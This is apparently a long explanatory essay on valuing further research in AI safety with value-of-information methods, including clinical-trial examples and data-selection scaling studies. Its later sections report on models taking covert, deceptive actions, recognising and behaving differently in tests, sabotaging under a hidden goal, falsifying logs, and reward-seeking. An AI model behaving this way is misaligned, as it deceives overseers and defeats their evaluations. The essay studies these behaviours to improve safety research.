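| 2,000 | $547,000 | $40,000 | $507,000 |
| 3,000 | $575,000 | $60,000 | $515,000 |
| 5,000 | $601,000 | $100,000 | $501,000 |
| 10,000 | $621,000 | $200,000 | $421,000 |

Just repeating the pilot captures more than a third of the EVPI. The net benefit peaks at about 3,000 conversations per model but is nearly flat between 2,000 and 5,000, so the team would gain little from finding the exact optimum.

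A power calculation would have given a similar sample size, since 80% power against an effect of 3 points takes about 2,600 conversations per model. But the match is partly luck, because a power calculation doesn't take cost into account. If experts had to read the conversations and each pair cost $200, the best size would fall to about 700, while at $2 a pair it would rise to about 10,000.

Heath, Hunink and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*, call the usual method "error-driven" because it fixes the rates of false positives and false negatives and calculates the sample size from them. They prefer a "value-driven" design, which adds participants until another would cost more than the extra information is worth. *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* (2005) also criticizes the conventional rates, because researchers allow a 5% chance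 of a false positive regardless of what a false positive would cost.

In *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018) calculated a sample size for a French trial of remote consultations for nursing-home patients with chronic wounds. At 300 patients, adding one more to each group would cost about €4,500 and add about €7,200 of value. At 328, the added value fell just below the cost, so they chose that size. The conventional calculation gave 306. But their method starts from an assumed effect instead of a prior, so it would not correct for an inflated pilot estimate.

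### Why significance should not decide adoption

A significance test compares the result with zero, but the team needs to compare it with 3 points. In a follow-up with 2,000 conversations per model, any reduction above 2.3 points would be significant. A reduction of 2.8 points would have a p-value of about 0.02 but would still be too small to justify the method's cost.

The test can also block a treatment that is probably worth having. The health economist Karl Claxton, who was concerned about this, argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that choices between treatments should rest on expected benefit rather than statistical significance. The 2001 paper on Alzheimer's disease, which separated the decision to adopt a treatment from the decision to do more research, gives the reasoning. A patient has to receive either the new treatment or the current one, so doctors can't postpone the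 choice, and waiting for significance means choosing the current treatment. The benefit lost by wrongly keeping the old treatment counts exactly as much as the benefit lost by wrongly adopting the new one, because which treatment came first is a historical accident. A rule that demands strong evidence only for the new treatment will therefore lose more benefit than it saves.

Claxton and colleagues estimated the loss for the drug donepezil. Valuing a year of life in full health at $50,000, they estimated that the drug brought a net benefit of $1,220 per patient over about four years, with a standard deviation of $2,168. It had a 68% chance of being worth its cost, which is far from significant by any convention. Rejecting it for that reason would have cost American patients an expected $1,064 million over the years in which doctors were likely to use it.

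They did not conclude that the evidence was good enough, because the EVPI came to about $390 per patient, or $339 million for some 872,000 patients, far more than a trial would cost. The same figures therefore supported both using the drug and considering further research on it. The analysis could also guide what to study. Learning exactly how long the drug kept working was worth up to $270 million, whereas a perfect estimate of its effect during the first 24 weeks, which the existing trial had covered, was worth $84 million. Economists call each of these values the expected value of partial perfect information. A safety team might likewise gain more from learning whether the honesty method survives further training than from measuring its immediate effect more precisely.

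Bader and colleagues add that a false positive may do no harm, because if two treatments work equally well and cost the same, nobody loses by picking either one. Errors matter only when the treatments differ a lot.

Claxton's rule depends on a realistic expected value. A team that applied it to the raw estimate of 6 points would adopt the honesty method and expect to gain $3 million. With the shrunken estimate, the team would expect to lose money by adopting it. Many people probably value significance tests as a defence against lucky results, and anyone who gives up the tests without shrinking the estimates loses that defence.

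### A significant result that isn't worth following up

Suppose another team works in a field where training methods rarely have much effect. True effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team's pilot has the same standard error of 3.7 points and finds a reduction of 8.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. The costs and benefits of adoption are the same as before.

This result is larger than the first team's, and it is significant, but the weight on the pilot is only about 7%. The expected effect is therefore 0.5 points, and the chance that the true effect exceeds 3 points is about 1 in 180. If it does, it would exceed 3 by only 0.3 points on average. The EVPI is about $1,700, so the team couldn't justify even 100 more conversations per model, which would cost $2,000 at $20 a pair. The first team, whose result was not significant, should buy about 3,000 per model.

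The prior makes the difference, so it is worth seeing how the first team's answer changes with it. All the priors in this table are centred on zero:

| Prior standard deviation (points) | Expected effect (points) | Best choice now | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Do not adopt | $1,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 | Do not adopt | $160,000 |
| 3 | 2.3 | Do not adopt | $640,000 |
| 5 | 3.8 | Adopt | $820,000 |
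| 10 | 5.3 | Adopt | $550,000 |

People with different priors may disagree about whether to use the method, but all except the believer in the first row should want the follow-up. With 2,000 conversations per model, its EVSI exceeds its $40,000 cost in the other four rows. EVPI is highest when the expected effect is close to the break-even point and the remaining uncertainty is large. It falls when the evidence clearly favours one choice, even if the exact effect is still very uncertain.

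The $1,700 figure is much more sensitive to assumptions than the $640,000 figure, because it comes from the far tail of a bell curve. Suppose that 99 out of 100 methods in the second team's field follow the same narrow curve, and the hundredth is a breakthrough that reduces deception by 8 points. An estimate of 8.2 points would then mean a 9% chance that the team had found the breakthrough. The team still shouldn't adopt the method, since the expected effect is only 1.2 points, but the EVPI rises to about $450,000. Before dismissing a striking result because "nothing in this field ever works", a team should therefore ask how sure it is that there are no exceptions, since one in a hundred is enough to justify a follow-up.

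### A hip-fracture trial valued partway through

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden used this kind of analysis on their own unfinished trial of patients aged 70 or over having surgery for a broken hip. In one group, doctors gave fluids and a heart drug to reach a set target for oxygen delivery; the other group received routine fluid treatment. The researchers planned to enrol 460 patients. After the first 100, 15 of 49 patients in the target group had complications, against 19 of 50 in the routine group. The result was promising but noisy, with a relative risk of 0.81 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.40.

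In *Value of information*, Bartha, Davidson and colleagues (2013) asked whether the trial should continue to be funded. They combined the interim result with data from registries and earlier studies to model patients' costs and health over five years. The new treatment both saved money and improved health in 76% of the simulations. Valuing a year of full health at €20,000, they calculated an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of €204 per patient. To estimate the total, they counted only patients over 80, who have about 6,440 such operations a year in Sweden, and assumed that the treatment would stay in use for five years. This gave roughly 30,400 patients after discounting and a total EVPI of €6.19 million, or €10.2 million if a year of full health was valued at €50,000. They concluded that it was reasonable to keep funding the trial as long as it cost less than €6.19 million, and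 expected recruitment to take four more years.

The trial had already ended when the valuation appeared. Bartha, Arfwedson and colleagues (2013) had reported the final results three months earlier in *Randomized controlled trial of goal-directed haemodynamic treatment*. They had stopped after 150 patients because recruitment was too slow. The relative risk was 0.79, almost the same as before, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.16. A reduction of that size would matter to patients, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

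The slow recruitment shows how a real study can fall short of perfect information, though it doesn't prove the valuation wrong. An EVPI above the cost is necessary but not sufficient for a study to be worthwhile. The group compared the trial's cost with the value of removing all uncertainty, but even with all 460 patients the trial could have removed only part of it. The trial also might never have finished, and a funder should reduce the EVSI to account for that risk. Finally, only 27% of patients in the target group reached the oxygen target, so a larger trial would just have measured more precisely the effect of a treatment that doctors mostly failed to deliver.

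The group also mixed two ways of thinking. It justified continuing the research partly by "the rules of classical statistical inference" and said the interim result ruled out routine use because it wasn't significant. But by Claxton's argument, a treatment that probably saves money and improves health is a candidate for use while the research continues.

### What a large study of AI can cost

The invented follow-up is cheap because it needs only more conversations with two existing models. Studies with human participants cost more. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a personal account by one of the people who ran a trial of AI in biology with the research group Active Site. The team recruited 153 novices and randomly gave them either a language model or only the internet. The novices then spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed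 to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. That is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, according to the account. Its author thinks skilled staff are a greater obstacle than money. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would have added little to it.

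The AI models did not significantly improve success across the core tasks. The result was still informative, because most experts had expected otherwise and several lowered their estimates of the risk. Whether it was worth $1.9 million depends on how it changed companies' and governments' decisions, such as how soon they needed stronger safeguards. The account recommends that companies think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards, which is also the only way to work out what such a trial is worth before running it.

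The team with the honesty method could not justify a study at that price, because its EVPI is $640,000. But Claxton and colleagues point out that others can use research findings at no extra cost, which is why they multiply the value per patient by the number of patients. If four developers faced the same decision with the same stakes, a study as informative as the 2,000-conversation follow-up would be worth $2.2 million to them together, but none would have reason to pay for it alone. The METR account suggests that AI companies pool their contributions, or that government institutes run the trials.

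### Putting a price on safety

Even in medicine, few people make these calculations. SMDM, a society for research on medical decision making, advertised a course in June 2026 by saying that researchers had rarely used the methods to set priorities or design studies. It blamed unfamiliarity, measures that are hard to interpret, doubts about the assumptions, and difficult computations. The computations are hardly difficult for a choice between two options, but the doubts about assumptions still apply. In AI safety, the most doubtful assumption is the value placed on an improvement, because nobody knows what removing a percentage point of deception is worth.

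Claxton and colleagues reply that a price is unavoidable, because every decision to fund or refuse a study implies one. A team that turns down a $40,000 follow-up has implicitly judged that what it might learn is worth less than $40,000. Claxton and colleagues would rather people made speculative judgements openly, where others can dispute them, than silently and perhaps inconsistently.

Although a price is always implied, people may not be able to name the right one. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem by finding the lowest price at which the study would pay for itself. Suppose that using the honesty method still costs $3 million and the follow-up costs $40,000. The follow-up then pays for itself if removing a point of deception is worth more than about $560,000. Below that price, the method would have to remove more than 5.4 points to justify its cost, and the pilot result implies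 only a 10% chance of that. So people who value a point at $1 million can agree to run the study with people who value it at $10 million. Only someone who thinks the value may be near $560,000 needs a more exact estimate.

When the cost of adopting is also hard to price, the team can measure the value of information in units of the outcome instead of money. In one example from Jackson and colleagues, the decision-maker would introduce a clean-air policy only if it prevented more than 500 strokes, so the value of information is measured in strokes. The honesty team could decide directly that the method is worth using if it reduces deception by more than 3 points. The follow-up study would then be worth a 0.55-point reduction in deception, and the team would only need to judge whether that is worth $40,000.

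Break-even analysis helps less when the harm is rare and catastrophic. A percentage point of deception could be harmless flattery or a model hiding sabotage, and an average over test conversations doesn't distinguish between them. Claxton and colleagues accept that decision-makers may care especially about catastrophes, and recommend building that concern into the measure of benefit. An AI developer would do this by weighting each kind of deception by its severity before the study begins. Choosing those weights is difficult, and a significance test on the unweighted rate doesn't make it easier.

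### Results that age and studies that cause delay

The value of a study also depends on how long people can use the result. Bader and colleagues recommend a finite time horizon because technologies, prices and evidence change. Claxton and colleagues assumed that the Alzheimer's drug would be in use for two to eight years. AI models are replaced much sooner. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on the cost of testing language models, notes that every new release needs its own evaluation and that fair comparison often requires retesting older models. A suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five repetitions, takes a million calls per model.

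Suppose the developer will replace the honesty team's model after 12 months, and the costs and benefits of the method build up evenly over that time. If the follow-up takes three months, the team can act on the result for only nine, and the EVSI falls from $550,000 to about $410,000. If it takes nine months, the EVSI is about $140,000. If the whole project took more than a year from planning to results, as the biology trial did, it would be worth nothing unless the result also applied to the next model. A small, fast study can therefore be better value than a large, slow one. The METR account suggests a compromise for its own field, with quick benchmarks on every release and a full trial about every six months to check that the benchmarks are still informative. It adds that this works only if companies can tighten the safeguards on a model after its release.

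Heath and colleagues count the benefit that people lose while they wait as part of a study's cost. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* does too, and repeats the valuation at each look at the data. The team's loss depends on what it does during the study. With a prior standard deviation of 3 points, the best choice for now is to leave the method out, so the only loss from waiting is that the result will be useful for less time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the method has an expected net benefit of about $840,000 a year, and withholding it during a three-month study would cost about $210,000. The team could avoid that loss by adopting the method at once and running the study alongside.

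## Confounded pilots and what more data cannot fix

The calculations so far have treated luck as the only thing wrong with the honesty method's estimate. But the pilot may also have a confounder, such as a grader that is lenient towards short answers. A follow-up with 2,000 conversations per model would then measure the grader's leniency more precisely, mixed in with whatever the method really does. It helps to write the estimate as a sum:

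estimate = true effect + bias + noise

Noise is chance error, and collecting ten times as many conversations cuts it by about two-thirds. Bias is the part of the measured gap between the two models that comes from a confounder, and it is just as large with 20,000 conversations as with 200. A confounder causes bias only if it affects the two models differently. If the grader raises the same number of false alarms for both, the false alarms don't change the difference between them.

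### A biased pilot in numbers

The team can't know the size of the bias, or it would subtract it. Suppose the bias could favour either model, and the team gives it a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, the same spread as the true effects of such methods. The shrinkage formula then has an extra term at the bottom:

adjusted effect = 9/(9 + 9 + 14) × 6 ≈ 1.7 points

Allowing for bias lowers the expected effect of the method from 2.3 points to about 1.7, and the chance that it helps at all from 84% to 75%. Of the 6 points in the estimate, the team should now attribute about 1.7 to the method, 1.7 to bias and 2.6 to luck.

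If the team repeats the pilot with the same design and 2,000 conversations per model, and finds 6 points again, the result is about five standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million. But the expected effect rises only to 2.8 points, below the 3 points at which the method breaks even. Even with unlimited conversations, the expected effect would rise only to 3.0 points, because the team still couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the method and how much from the confounder.

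The table gives the EVSI of several follow-ups, in points of deception removed. A follow-up with the same design has exactly the same bias as the pilot, while the clean design removes it.

| Conversations per model | Same design | Clean design |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The 2,000-conversation repeat was worth 0.55 points when the team ignored bias, but it is worth 0.10 once they account for it. A clean study with a fifth as many conversations is worth more than 0.20. About 190 clean conversations per model would be as informative as an unlimited number of confounded ones. If a point is worth $1 million and each pair of conversations costs $20, the team could spend up to about $160,000 removing the confounder and still do better than with the large repeat.

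So the first funding after a promising pilot should often go toward removing a confounder, depending on how large the bias might be. If the bias has a standard deviation below about 1.9 points, the repeat with 2,000 conversations is better than the clean study with 400. No real study is perfectly clean, but a second test with 2,000 conversations and an equally large bias from an unrelated source would still be worth 0.18 points. A different design is therefore better than repeating the same one, even when both are flawed.

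Assuming that the bias averages zero probably overstates the method's effect, since researchers usually build a pilot around the new technique and many confounders make it look better than it is. If the team expects the bias to add 2 points on average, the adjusted effect is 1.1 points.

Bias also weakens the case for taking the prior from the team's own archive. Subtracting chance error from the spread of 50 old pilots left a standard deviation of 3 points, but that figure includes both true effects and biases. If bias accounts for half the variance, the honesty method's adjusted effect is 1.2 points instead of 2.3. To expose the problem, the team would have to rerun some old pilots with another grader or another kind of test, because the biases would recur if the pilots were rerun unchanged.

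### Common confounders and how to check for them

An untreated model is a weak baseline. Suppose that a one-line instruction to be honest would cut deception from 20% to 16%. The honesty method then adds only 2 points to what the developer could have had almost for free, and the decision should rest on those 2 points. The team should therefore include the cheapest serious alternative in the pilot. (Such comparisons later hurt sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model.)

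A comparison can be unfair even when the competing method is strong, if the team spends weeks tuning its own method and runs the other once on default settings. Part of the resulting advantage is the winner's curse from picking the best of many settings, and testing the chosen setting on fresh conversations removes that part. The fresh test doesn't remove the real improvement from tuning, which might have helped the competing method too, so both methods need the same number of tuning attempts.

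Lost capability can look like safety, because a model that stops doing tasks also stops deceiving people while doing them. Suppose the trained model refused to answer in 60 of its 200 conversations and deceived in 28 of the other 140. It would have deceived in 20% of the conversations it answered, the same rate as the untreated model. The team should report refusals and completed tasks alongside deception, and include tasks that the model can complete honestly.

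A model grader that favours one style can also produce the whole result. If the trained model still deceives in 40 conversations, but the grader misses three in ten because the answers are short, it will flag only 28. People who don't know which model wrote which answer should read a random sample from both models, including answers that the grader passed. If they read only the flagged ones, they will catch false alarms but no misses. The grader could also mark the same answers again after someone has rewritten them to a common length. A test scored on what the model did, such as whether it altered a file, would be better still.

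Two other problems are chance errors that more conversations don't reduce. One comes from training a single copy of the model. A starting number, called the seed, determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the deception rate varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one trained copy and 2,000 conversations per model, the full standard error is about 2.3 points, not 1.2. If the team trains five copies and tests each on 400 conversations, the error falls to about 1.5 points with no more testing.

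Test items may also not be independent. If the 200 conversations are rewordings of 20 scenarios, more rewordings may add almost no information. The team should calculate the standard error by scenario and write new scenarios, preferably with help from people who didn't design the training. Otherwise the result may reflect habits that the designers brought to both the training and the test.

### Models that recognise a test

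Language models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

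Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or go along with a harmful request because it thinks nothing is at stake. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The models that most often misjudged the test's purpose had the largest gaps. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests far more often when it thought the test measured ability than when it thought the test measured safety.

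The simplest check is to count the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, drop them, and see whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this for a gap between cues from the user and cues from a tool. The gap remained, and in three models it widened slightly. This check can't settle whether test awareness caused the result, because the remaining transcripts may differ in other ways and models don't always mention what they have noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no hint of awareness, and the signal barely correlated with what the models wrote.

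A stronger check is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models this greatly reduced the bias in almost all of those that were told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study from a couple of days' work, added one line about a benchmark of agent behaviour to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. So a clean result on one model may not hold for its successor. Hsu and Arnesen, however, found no significant change when they told models only that they were being evaluated. Naming the objective did change the results, and naming a wrong objective moved them the other way. The notes in the other two studies both mentioned behaviour, which may be why they worked.

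The honesty team could therefore tell both models that the test is about honesty. If the deception rate then falls from 20% to 14% in the untreated model and stays at 14% in the trained model, the training may have taught the model little more than to recognise honesty tests. Running 200 conversations per model would cost $4,000, at $20 per pair of conversations.

The team could also use real conversations, which don't look like tests. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* has the new model continue real conversations that have been stripped of identifying details. Only developers have many recent conversations. Public collections are an alternative, but OpenAI warned that older chats may not bring out the failures that occur in current use.

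### The 2025 study of training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published a pilot with a very large effect and a serious confounder. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models rarely do this in a sustained way, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

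*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by Apollo's head, describes how researchers trained the released versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow a short set of principles, starting with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. The models first worked through tasks with the principles in view. The researchers kept the transcripts in which a model both acted honestly and reasoned from the principles, and trained the models on them with the principles removed. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only actions, because rewarding reasoning could teach the models to write reasoning that pleases a grader.

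In most of the training tasks, a model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and report the problem. A model that always refused could have earned full reward on these tasks, so the researchers added nearly identical ones that it could complete honestly. This guards against mistaking lost capability for safety.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these than had built the training tasks, and they had used different methods. People read the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only the unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn estimated that this took six full-time staff several days. A looser definition would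 roughly double all the rates.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for a fall that large across so many tests. But the models could have learned either to be honest in general or to recognize tests of deception and be honest only in those. Stated awareness of being tested rose to about 5% of transcripts for both models, roughly double the earlier rate for o3. It rose even though the researchers had removed test-aware transcripts before training, as Hobbhahn reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

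To find out whether test awareness affected behaviour, the researchers deleted passages in which a model had mentioned a test and had the model continue until no trace of the idea remained. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They then inserted test-aware reasoning into transcripts that had none, and covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

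Awareness therefore suppresses covert actions, but stated awareness can't account for most of the fall. In o3, the share of transcripts with stated awareness rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if all of those extra transcripts would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would explain only about 3 of the 12.6 points. Hobbhahn also thought it very unlikely that awareness explained the whole reduction. However, this estimate leaves out awareness that the models didn't state, which the study had no way to measure.

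The training had a smaller effect on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where it cut deception by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there and cautioned against a direct comparison. It did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but named awareness of testing as one possible reason. For a developer deciding whether to use the training, a halving is the more sensible planning figure, at least for everyday deception.

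The researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging GPT-5 and then applied the anti-scheming training. The model became less likely to sabotage and tended to do it openly when it did, though the researchers still found covert cases. In another test, they followed the anti-scheming training with coding training that used more than 100 times as much compute. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, far below the original rate. Both results suggest that the anti-scheming training had a lasting effect, but a model that had learned to recognise tests might have produced similar numbers.

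Later work made the confounder look worse. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026 as part of the joint work between Apollo and OpenAI, tracked awareness through part of o3's original training, before any safety training. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, so developers can't avoid the problem simply by leaving out anti-scheming training. In one test, which tempts a model to falsify logs, a version from late in that earlier training misbehaved in 95.2% of cases and the released o3 in 0.7%. Reasoning about oversight and grading also fell between the two versions, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

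Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed the limits of editing the reasoning. They trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use, then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap between the two settings was still 7 points in one model and 65 points in another. The 2025 experiment may therefore have removed mentions of the test but left much of the awareness of being tested in place.

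In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner design. It trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the model's grader rewards, then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise of honesty to succeed. For a version from late in o3's training, again without safety training, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy trained to believe that it rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies faced the same test, so recognising it as a test would not by itself produce the difference.

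The same design could test the 2025 method directly by giving the opposing beliefs to models with and without the anti-scheming training. If the trained model stayed honest whatever it believed about the grader, that would be much stronger evidence than another thousand runs of the original tests.

Apollo and OpenAI have put much of their later effort into the confounder. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes tests of current models the organisation's second priority, behind research on whether and how scheming will arise in future ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces an agreement for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will look for attempts to subvert oversight during training and in OpenAI's own use of its models, as well as in tests.

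## How well results on small models carry over to large ones

Even if the team removes every confounder and runs enough conversations to know the honesty method's effect almost exactly, it knows that effect only for the small model it tested. The calculations so far have assumed that the developer would use the method on the same model. More often, a team tests on a small model because it costs less and hopes to use the method on one ten or a thousand times larger. The method may have a smaller or larger effect there, and the team can't find out which by running more conversations with the small model.

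A method's effect can differ between small and large models for ordinary reasons. The method can depend on an ability that only larger models have, or correct a mistake that larger models don't make. The baseline also changes with size. If the untreated large model deceives people in only 5% of conversations, no method can reduce that rate by 6 percentage points. A training setting that works well at one size may also work badly at another.

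### What imperfect transfer costs

The team can express its doubt as a correlation between the true effects of such methods on small models and their true effects on large ones. Suppose the effects average zero at both sizes, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then the expected effect on the large model is the expected effect on the small one (2.3 points) multiplied by the correlation. The table shows how the value of further research, in points of deception removed, varies with the correlation if the method must still remove 3 points to be worth using.

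| Correlation | Expected effect on large model | EVSI: 2,000 conversations, small model | EVSI: unlimited conversations, small model | EVSI: 400 conversations, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, 400 conversations with the large model are worth nearly as much as unlimited conversations with the small one. At a correlation of 0.6, those 400 conversations are worth about four times as much as 2,000 with the small model. If a point is worth $1 million, the difference is about $185,000, which the team could spend on training the large model with the method.

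So the right next step depends heavily on a number that the pilot can't provide. The most careful measurements of how well small experiments predict large ones come from work on a different problem, choosing training data.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining a large model on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so they compare the datasets on small models and train the large model on the one that performs best. They cannot check whether they chose correctly, because they never train a large model on the other datasets.

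In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets, some well-known and others made by filtering or mixing those. For each dataset, they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests.

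Their main measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a small experiment picks the option that wins at full scale:

decision accuracy = pairs in which the small and large models agree on the winner / all pairs

In each pair of datasets, the full-scale winner was the one with the better average result across three runs at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would pick the winner 50% of the time. Ranking the datasets by their results at 150 million parameters picked it about 80% of the time, or in roughly 240 of the 300 possible pairs, using about 2% of the compute of a full-size run.

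If the scores follow a bell curve, decision accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between small-scale and large-scale scores. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, and an accuracy of 70% to about 0.6. Noise in the small runs lowers both the accuracy and the correlation, so the correlation between the datasets' true merits at the two sizes must be somewhat higher than 0.8.

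Decision accuracy counts every mistake equally, although picking the worse of two nearly identical datasets does little harm. In that respect, the 80% figure understates how useful small experiments are. But many of the 300 pairs are easy because they compare a good dataset with a poor one. A developer choosing among the three or four best candidates is comparing datasets of more similar quality and should expect to get fewer of those comparisons right.

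Predictions became steadily more accurate as the small experiment used more compute, but the amount needed varied enormously between tests. A small experiment could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than guessing until they came from partly trained full-size models.

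A more elaborate approach is to test each dataset at several small sizes, fit a curve called a scaling law, and extend it to the full size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute. A scaling law can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes, which a ranking at one size can't. The trend lines they plotted did cross often, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For a team that only wants to rank its options, testing them at the largest size its compute allows seems to be at least as good as testing them at several smaller sizes.

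A finer measure did help. A pass/fail score records only whether a model picks the right answer, while a continuous measure records how much probability the model gives that answer, which can rise long before the model starts getting questions right. On two coding tests that were too hard for the small models, switching to the continuous measure raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. With such measures, five well-known benchmarks became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the full compute. Two mathematics tests showed no such gain, and pass/fail scores tended to predict better once the experiment used at least a tenth of the full compute.

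The honesty team could apply this idea to tests with fixed answers by recording how much probability each model gives to the deceptive answer, as well as whether the model chose it.

### Which tests to trust

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same 25 datasets to study why small-model results carry over to large models better on some tests than on others. They defined a test's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest model scores, divided by the average score. They defined its noise as how much one model's score varies over the last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average.

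Noise, measured as how much a model's scores vary within a single training run, can substitute for the variation between repeated runs, which takes more compute to measure. To check this, researchers trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their starting values, and the other ten only in the order of their training data. The tests with widely varying scores between those runs also had widely varying scores within a run.

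Neither signal nor noise on its own predicted a test's decision accuracy. Their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. (Heineman and colleagues call it a signal-to-noise ratio, but it describes a test, whereas the ratio used so far describes one technique's effect.)

Suppose the methods in the honesty team's archive produced deception rates between 12% and 22% on one test, and each model's rate varied by about 2 points. The ratio of spread to noise is 5. On another test, the rates ranged from 10% to 40% and each model's rate varied by 3 points, for a ratio of 10. The second test is noisier, but it is the better guide because it separates the methods three times as widely.

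A team can also improve a test it already has. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging a model's results over several checkpoints. Dropping the noisiest parts of a test also helped, even when doing so left fewer than half the questions.

A test with little noise can still mislead if a training setting is badly chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared versions of a dataset on a small model at two similar learning rates, both close to the best one. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.) Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of the datasets. Researchers normally train every candidate with one fixed configuration, so the winner may only be the dataset that best suits that configuration. The large run will have its own settings, so it is more useful to know which dataset does best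 when the settings are tuned for each. A safety team can partly check for this problem by repeating its comparison at two or three learning rates to see whether the same method wins.

*DataDecide* and *Signal and Noise* both measure capability over a narrow range of sizes. Their results on decision accuracy stop at 1 billion parameters, and the step from 150 million to 1 billion is only a factor of seven. Capability also usually rises with model size, which makes it easier to predict than a property that can either rise or fall.

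### Safety and model size

Safety can improve or worsen as models get larger. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, and in most families of open models the larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some trends reverse or follow a U shape, in which case extrapolating from small models predicts a change in the wrong direction.

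The same paper describes limited research on safety and scale. Most studies cover only two to five model sizes or mix models from different families, which differ in much more than size. Many stop at 70 billion parameters, and they define "safety level" differently. No study in this literature is comparable to *DataDecide*, which would mean testing 25 safety techniques at 14 sizes, so safety teams have no measured decision accuracy for their own field. Using the 80% from *DataDecide* instead would be optimistic.

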